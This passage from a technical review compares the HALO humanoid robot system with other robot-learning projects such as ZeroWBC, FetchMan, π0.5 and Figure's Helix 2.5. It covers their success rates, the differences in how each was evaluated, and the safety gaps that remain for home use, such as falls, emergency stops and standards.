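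ZeroWBC also plans the whole body, but it produces the complete movement from one image before the robot sets off. If someone then moves the chair, the robot will still try to sit where the chair used to be. The team tried replanning along the way, but a delay of about 400 milliseconds made the robot lag and jitter. HALO replans faster, so it can respond to a moved chair while it is still walking.

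### Does the tracker need to see?

HALO's tracker uses depth input, while the trackers in VLK and ZeroWBC receive no visual input. Depth raised HALO's success rate at sitting in simulation by 10 percentage points, but VLK and ZeroWBC made larger gains in other ways.

ZeroWBC compared two blind trackers on the real robot. One was SONIC, a widely used general tracker. The other received a higher reward in training for putting the pelvis, hands and feet in the right places in the room, even if the joint angles then strayed from the plan. Success at sitting on a sofa rose from 24 of 50 trials with SONIC to 42 with the second tracker, and success at moving a box rose from 8 to 32. The trackers also differ in other ways, so the change in reward may not explain the whole gain.

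In VLK, each frame of the plan also includes a label for each wrist that indicates whether that wrist should be touching the box. The robot picked a box up from the floor in 34 of 40 trials with the labels and in none of 10 without them. HALO's tracker receives no such information. This result suggests that contact labels would be a good first addition, at least for pushing.

Depth may still be needed for some movements. Neither VLK nor ZeroWBC tested crouching or crawling under furniture, where an error of a few centimetres can make the robot hit its head.

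### Is HALO the first of its kind?

None of these papers contradicts HALO's claim to be the first system to combine a tracker that can see with whole-body plans generated on the robot. VLK and ZeroWBC have blind trackers and generate their plans on separate computers. GRAIL's tracker for stairs and chairs uses a map of surface heights in simulation. On the real robot, a network on a desktop computer replaces that tracker. The network turns camera images into internal codes for SONIC but doesn't produce a whole-body plan. FetchMan and DoorMan don't generate whole-body plans either, and Hu and colleagues describe TANGO's tracker as blind.

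But the claim depends on combining a tracker that can see with running everything on the robot. Trackers that can see existed before HALO, and Park and colleagues cite a September 2026 paper, *PGMT: Perceptive General Motion Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, that may describe another. Running everything on the robot is an engineering achievement, but a smaller step than inventing a tracker that can see.

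Hu and colleagues also call HALO "unique in chaining skills online", based on a table of five systems that marks VLK as unable to do tasks with several steps. Yet Wang and colleagues show VLK taking a real G1 through six stages of walking, picking up and putting down, using successive prompts. They don't explain whether a person or a program switches the prompts, and they give no success rate. If a person does, HALO's automatic switching is still an important difference, but VLK deserved at least partial credit in the table. *Being-0*, which isn't in the table, was already using a vision-language model to choose a humanoid's skills in 2025, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on chaining skills.

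The table's count of training environments also exaggerates HALO's lead. It lists 1,000 for HALO and 2 for GRAIL, but Xie and colleagues used those two basic rooms only for interactions with objects, and also generated 1,000 different arrangements of kerbs, slopes and stairs. The table omits FetchMan, which has 150,000 scenes. Hu and colleagues discuss it in the text and object that all those scenes serve a single task. That is a fair point, although Rayyan and colleagues also trained a version that fetches many kinds of object, which succeeded in 62% of simulated trials. HALO's advantage is that it learned six quite different whole-body skills in varied rooms, and the number of rooms is a poor measure of that.

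The claim that HALO's real-world test was more rigorous is mostly justified. HALO had the most real-world trials among the compared systems with known totals, and it was tested in six places, compared with three for TANGO. According to Hu and colleagues, the GRAIL and ZeroWBC papers don't specify the number of test locations. Their table also marks GRAIL as tested on new objects but not in new environments. The environment rating seems too strict, because GRAIL's training data came entirely from software, so the real rooms were probably new to the robot too.

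### Why the success rates can't be ranked

HALO's robot got through 93% of doors and DoorMan 83%, but HALO's doors were already half open. DoorMan had to find the handle, turn it, push or pull the door against its hinge and walk a metre past the frame, so its 83% was probably harder to achieve.

Scoring rules differ even when the tasks sound the same. In simulation, HALO's robot passes the walking test if it stops within a metre of the object. VLK's robot must stop within half a metre without touching the object. A robot that always stopped 80 centimetres away would pass only HALO's test.

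Sitting is one of the few skills that two of the teams tested on real robots. HALO's robot sat down in 51 of 60 trials. ZeroWBC's robot sat on sofas in 42 of 50 trials and on chairs in 38 of 50, although its team had removed every example involving a chair from the training data. Even if the chairs, rooms and rules had been identical, the difference between HALO's 85% and ZeroWBC's 76% with chairs would be 1.2 standard errors. Each team would need about 300 independent trials to detect a true difference of that size reliably.

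A shared test in simulation would be much cheaper, and Rayyan and colleagues have released one, FetchMan-Bench, with 100 fixed starting positions and common scoring rules. HALO couldn't take part because it can't grasp anything. Results in simulation may also not carry over to real hardware. Two variants of FetchMan, one with a different image encoder and one with a different way of representing movements, succeeded in 42% and 45% of simulated trials, but each failed all ten of its trials on the real robot. The standard version, before reinforcement learning, fell only from 67% in simulation to 57% on the real robot. HALO's published ablations may have the same problem, because they all took place in simulation.

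A useful shared test would therefore need real homes, preferably many. It could sensibly start with walking to a named object and sitting down, since HALO and ZeroWBC can already do both. The organisers would have to fix the starting distances, time limits and rules about touching furniture, and have people from outside the teams score the trials. They should report results separately for systems that scan a home beforehand or depend on an external computer, because those systems solve an easier problem.

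The test should also include a person steering the same robot, as Xue and colleagues did, to show roughly how hard the task is. Using DoorMan's walking controller, expert operators opened 80% of the doors and beginners 60%, compared with DoorMan's 83%. HALO's trials had no human operator for comparison, so nobody knows whether an expert would have managed 91% in the same six places or nearly 100%.

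## What is known about other robots in unfamiliar homes

Wheeled robots could find named objects in unfamiliar homes four years before HALO. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested Stretch, a small wheeled robot from Hello Robot, in six homes that nobody had mapped for it. They told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed, which could be in another room. The robot succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right kind of object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each step was a 25-centimetre move forward or a 30-degree turn.

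The team compared three control methods, with ten searches per method in each home.

| Method | How the robot chooses where to go | Success in simulation | Success in six homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | It builds a map and drives to the nearest unexplored area | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | It builds the same map, and a trained network picks a promising area for the object | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end | A network turns camera images directly into steps | 77% | 23% |

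In one search for a couch, the modular method took 84 steps. The classical method took 181, including a detour through the kitchen, and the end-to-end network failed after 121 steps because it had collided too often.

The modular method succeeded in 54 of 60 searches, and HALO's robot walked to the right object in 55 of 60 real trials. But the Stretch had to explore to find its target, while HALO can't search for objects out of view. HALO's advance is in how the robot uses its body. A Stretch doesn't have to balance, but it can't sit on a chair or crawl under a table.

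Apple's team could add a map like this to HALO. The map would still contain the box's last seen location after the camera turned away. HALO lacked that information when its robot came out from under a table facing the wrong way.

### Why the end-to-end network failed

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end network's sharp drop in performance to the difference between simulated and real images. As an example, they give a network trained on simulated images to label the objects in a picture. It scored 0.45 out of 1 on simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones.

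HALO's success rate at walking to objects fell only from 98% to 92%. The 2022 result was a reason to expect a larger drop, because HALO's motion generator also learned to turn simulated images into movement without a map. The drop was probably small in large part because HALO's Qwen encoder had already learned from real pictures.

A smaller experiment by Gervet and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested four versions of the end-to-end network in one real home, running ten searches with each. Two versions used an object-labelling network trained on simulated images, and neither found anything. The third used a labelling network trained on real images and succeeded once. The fourth did the same but skipped the reinforcement learning stage, and it succeeded three times. The order was reversed on the simulated benchmark, where the four versions had success rates of 77%, 71%, 61% and 48%,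 respectively.

Ten searches per version is very few, but the reversal is another reason to be careful with HALO's simulated ablations.

Gervet and colleagues also scanned that home, rebuilt it in simulation and repeated the same ten searches. The modular method succeeded in eight simulated searches and nine real ones, but it didn't fail on the same searches in both settings. Across all six homes, five of its six real failures came from the depth camera, which gave wrong readings for mirrors and televisions and sometimes made an open doorway look blocked. In the simulated benchmark, most failures came from flaws in the scanned homes, such as objects too distorted to recognise. HALO's failures could also differ in kind between simulation and real homes, despite its matching averages of 91%.

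### Robots that learn housework from people

Physical Intelligence, which makes control software for many kinds of robot, has tested its models on tidying. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers. The model's training data included about 400 hours of these robots doing housework in about 100 homes. It also included recordings from other robots, pictures and text from the web, and sessions in which experts talked a robot through a job one subtask at a time.

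The company then tested the robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The tasks were to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and the robots tried each task ten times in each home. A task often took two to five minutes. The robots got partial credit, so one that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. The company concludes that the robots succeeded consistently. These scores aren't comparable with HALO's success rates, because HALO's trials were scored only as pass or fail.

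The company also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104, while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock rooms generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained in the test rooms. HALO also got most of its benefit from the first hundred rooms, though real homes probably differ from one another more than rooms from a single generator do. Even with 104 locations, the company's model did much worse without the data from other sources.

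HALO's orchestrator, Qwen, is an off-the-shelf model with no robot training, and tests of π0.5 suggest this could be a weakness. π0.5 normally chooses its own subtasks, and it got better results that way than when a human expert chose them. When GPT-4 chose them from a list, the robots did worse than with any other method the company tried. Qwen may do better, because GPT-4 is an old model and HALO's list has only eleven subtasks. Training the orchestrator on HALO's own runs could still help, because it would learn what the robot's camera typically shows when a step has gone wrong.

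The π0.5 robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with opening some cabinets. Sometimes an arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, or the robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. The model also had little memory, which limits work across several rooms. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

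As of late October, Physical Intelligence's newest named model was π0.7, released in April. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can follow varied instructions in unseen environments, including multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the model also controlled an industrial two-arm robot that folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task on it. The T-shirt result is good evidence that skills can transfer between robots, but it wasn't a test in an unfamiliar home.

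In October Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other businesses. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from the company, describes a cycle in which customers record demonstrations, train a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. Customers' machines include a wheel loader that fills dump trucks. Most of the examples relied on models running in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. HALO runs on the robot, so it avoids that problem.

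### Figure's 420 trials in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian company that builds its own humanoids, ran the real-world test most similar to HALO's. The evidence from Figure varies considerably from one announcement to the next.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a four-minute video of a robot unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, and then reloading and starting the machine. The robot performs 61 actions without human help and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. As in HALO, the control system has three layers, and the lowest learned balance in simulation. The company gives no success rate or number of attempts, so the video shows only that the robot can do the task. According to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), Figure trained these earlier systems on data from the places where they would work.

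Figure published counts for the next version, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 17 September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the tests. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) gives the results for each task. The last column shows results for an otherwise identical model that hadn't first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recorded human activity.

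| Task | What counted as a success | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys are in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels are folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make a bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet are at the head of the bed, and the duvet is flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
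| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial counted as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the scorers didn't know which model was running.

Figure had trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores in other places, tuning a separate version of the model for each chore. The homes were new to the model, as were the toys, towels and bedding, which Figure brought after checking that they weren't in the training data for those chores. Similarly, HALO had been trained to sit, but not in the rooms where it was tested.

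#### Why 56% isn't worse than 91%

HALO's 91% looks much better than Figure's 56%, but a HALO trial tested one short movement. A living-room trial required the robot to pick up about 14 toys in a row. If each toy were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, a 40% success rate for the whole room would mean about 94% per toy:

$$0.40^{1/14} \approx 0.94$$

The same calculation gives about 89% per towel. If HALO had to make 14 movements in a row, each with a 91% chance of success, it would finish about 27% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, so these figures are rough.

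Figure's test also gives a better idea of how results vary between homes. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1, HALO's 360 trials in six places give about as much information as 52 independent trials. Figure's 420 trials in 30 homes would give as much as about 180, and the 95% interval for its success rate would be 49% to 64%.

Figure also ran its main comparison in real homes. The gap between 8% and 56% is far too large to be luck, and the two models differed only in whether they had learned from Index. However, the weaker model started from random weights, whereas HALO's encoder and Helix 02 both started from a vision-language model already trained on other data. The comparison therefore shows that training on Index first is much better than no earlier training, but not whether it is better than starting from a model like Qwen.

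#### Human data on a very large scale

Figure relies on a great many people to do the time-consuming work that Apple's team used simulation to avoid. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, adding about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate, they take less than nine minutes to record as many hours as HALO's entire corpus contains.

Index contains people's movements, so Figure still has to use other data to teach its robots particular chores, whereas every HALO episode already contains movements for the G1's own joints. But the human recordings include hands at work, which HALO's pipeline can't yet produce, and Figure found that success kept rising as it added more recordings. Simulation is still more practical for a team without 90,000 contributors.

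### Robots that households can order

Test homes are easier for robots than homes with people living in them. Figure rented its 30 homes, so the robots probably didn't have to work around a family, and staff could step in if something went wrong.

1X, a rival company, is taking orders from households for NEO, a humanoid robot. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives a price of $20,000 for early access, or $499 a month by subscription. In early October, 1X promised on its order page that US deliveries would start in 2026, with subscriptions to follow and other countries from 2027. Salvador treats these as plans rather than evidence that many households have a NEO, and gives no count of deliveries, completed chores, failures or injuries.

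NEO is supposed to arrive with basic autonomy. For new or complicated chores, the owner can schedule a remote expert to supervise it. This is a sensible way to sell a robot that is still learning, but it makes a claim such as "the robot did the laundry" hard to interpret without knowing how many minutes of human help each load took. The expert may also be able to see inside the home, so Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects and what the robot records.

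Remote specialists also help the robots at a laundry-folding service that uses models from Physical Intelligence and has customers in laundromats and homes. The service reports that folding has become better and faster and that the specialists intervene less often. Interventions per hour are probably a better measure for home robots than a success rate, because they show how much human work remains.

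HALO's real trials were scored differently, with a stuck robot counted as a failure, so nobody had to step in to finish the task. In a home, somebody would have to free a robot stuck under a table. HALO's orchestrator can ask an operator for help, but Hu and colleagues don't report how often it did so in the multi-step trials.

### What a home robot would need beyond HALO's tests

#### Hands, stairs and long hours

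None of HALO's six skills would let a robot do any of Figure's three chores, which all depend on picking things up. Adding hands would also require new sensors. Figure's current robot has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect a force equivalent to three grams. HALO has neither, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it performs worse as a result on tasks involving a lot of contact.

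The team didn't test stairs either. HALO's tracker can adapt its steps to what the depth camera detects, but every skill in its training stays on one floor. A fall on a staircase would also be much worse than one in a living room.

Long hours of work would expose problems that short trials can't, such as hot motors, loose cables and a camera that slowly shifts on its mount. HALO's 360 trials probably involved less than an hour of movement in total. Salvador reports that Figure's previous humanoid ran for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it moved more than 90,000 metal parts over ten months. BMW's account of that pilot mentions extra safety barriers and partitions, which few people would want in their homes.

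#### Children and pets

The people in HALO's training data serve as destinations for the robot to walk to. None of the six skills involves avoiding a person, and none of the published tests has a child or an animal running across the robot's path. The motion generator needs at least half a second to react to a new image. The tracker reacts faster, but its depth camera points downward and forward, so it can't detect a toddler standing behind the robot when the robot sits down.

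The training rewards don't distinguish between gentle and violent contact. The robot receives a small penalty when any part other than its hands and feet touches something with a force of one newton or more, about the weight of a small apple, but the penalty doesn't increase with the force. That is enough to teach a robot to keep its elbows off a table, but a robot that shares a room with children should be trained with a strong penalty for hard impacts.

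#### What happens when it falls

If the centre of mass of the 37.56 kg G1 drops by 60 centimetres in a fall, the energy released is

$$37.56 \times 9.81 \times 0.6 \approx 221 \text{ joules}$$

A 5-kilogram weight dropped from 4.5 metres releases about the same amount of energy. The robot's joints and the floor would absorb some of it, and any injury would depend on which part of the robot hit the person and where. The fall could still seriously hurt a small child. Figure's current robot weighs 61 kg, so it would release about 60% more energy over the same drop.

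In HALO's tests, a fall counts only as a failed trial. In simulation, the robot has fallen if its pelvis tilts by more than 60 degrees or stays below 30 centimetres for at least a second. This definition is useful for scoring a task, but it doesn't measure how hard the robot lands, and it excludes stumbles in which the robot knocks something over but recovers.

Even if none of the 31 failed real trials was a fall, 360 trials would be far too few to show that the robot is safe. When something never happens in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, which here is 0.8%. At that limit, a household robot making 50 such movements a day would fall every two or three days.

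Suppose a buyer would accept one fall a year. At 50 movements a day, the robot would make 18,250 movements a year, so a manufacturer would need about 55,000 in a row without a fall to support a claim that the robot falls no more often than that. At the average length of HALO's skills, that is roughly 110 hours of movement. A company with a few dozen robots could do this in a week, though it should spread the tests over many homes.

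#### Safety standards for robots that balance

Factories usually make a dangerous machine safe by cutting its power. This works for a Stretch or the wheeled robots used to test π0.5, which stay upright when their motors stop. A G1 collapses without power, so an emergency stop can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Crouching or sitting down first might be safer, but that takes time and requires a working controller.

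ISO 13482, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile robots that act as servants. It predates the current generation of walking humanoids. ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels, but only industrial ones, and a working group was still drafting it in 2025. Factories can protect people by training workers and keeping everyone else away from the robot, but these measures don't work in a home with a two-year-old or a dog.
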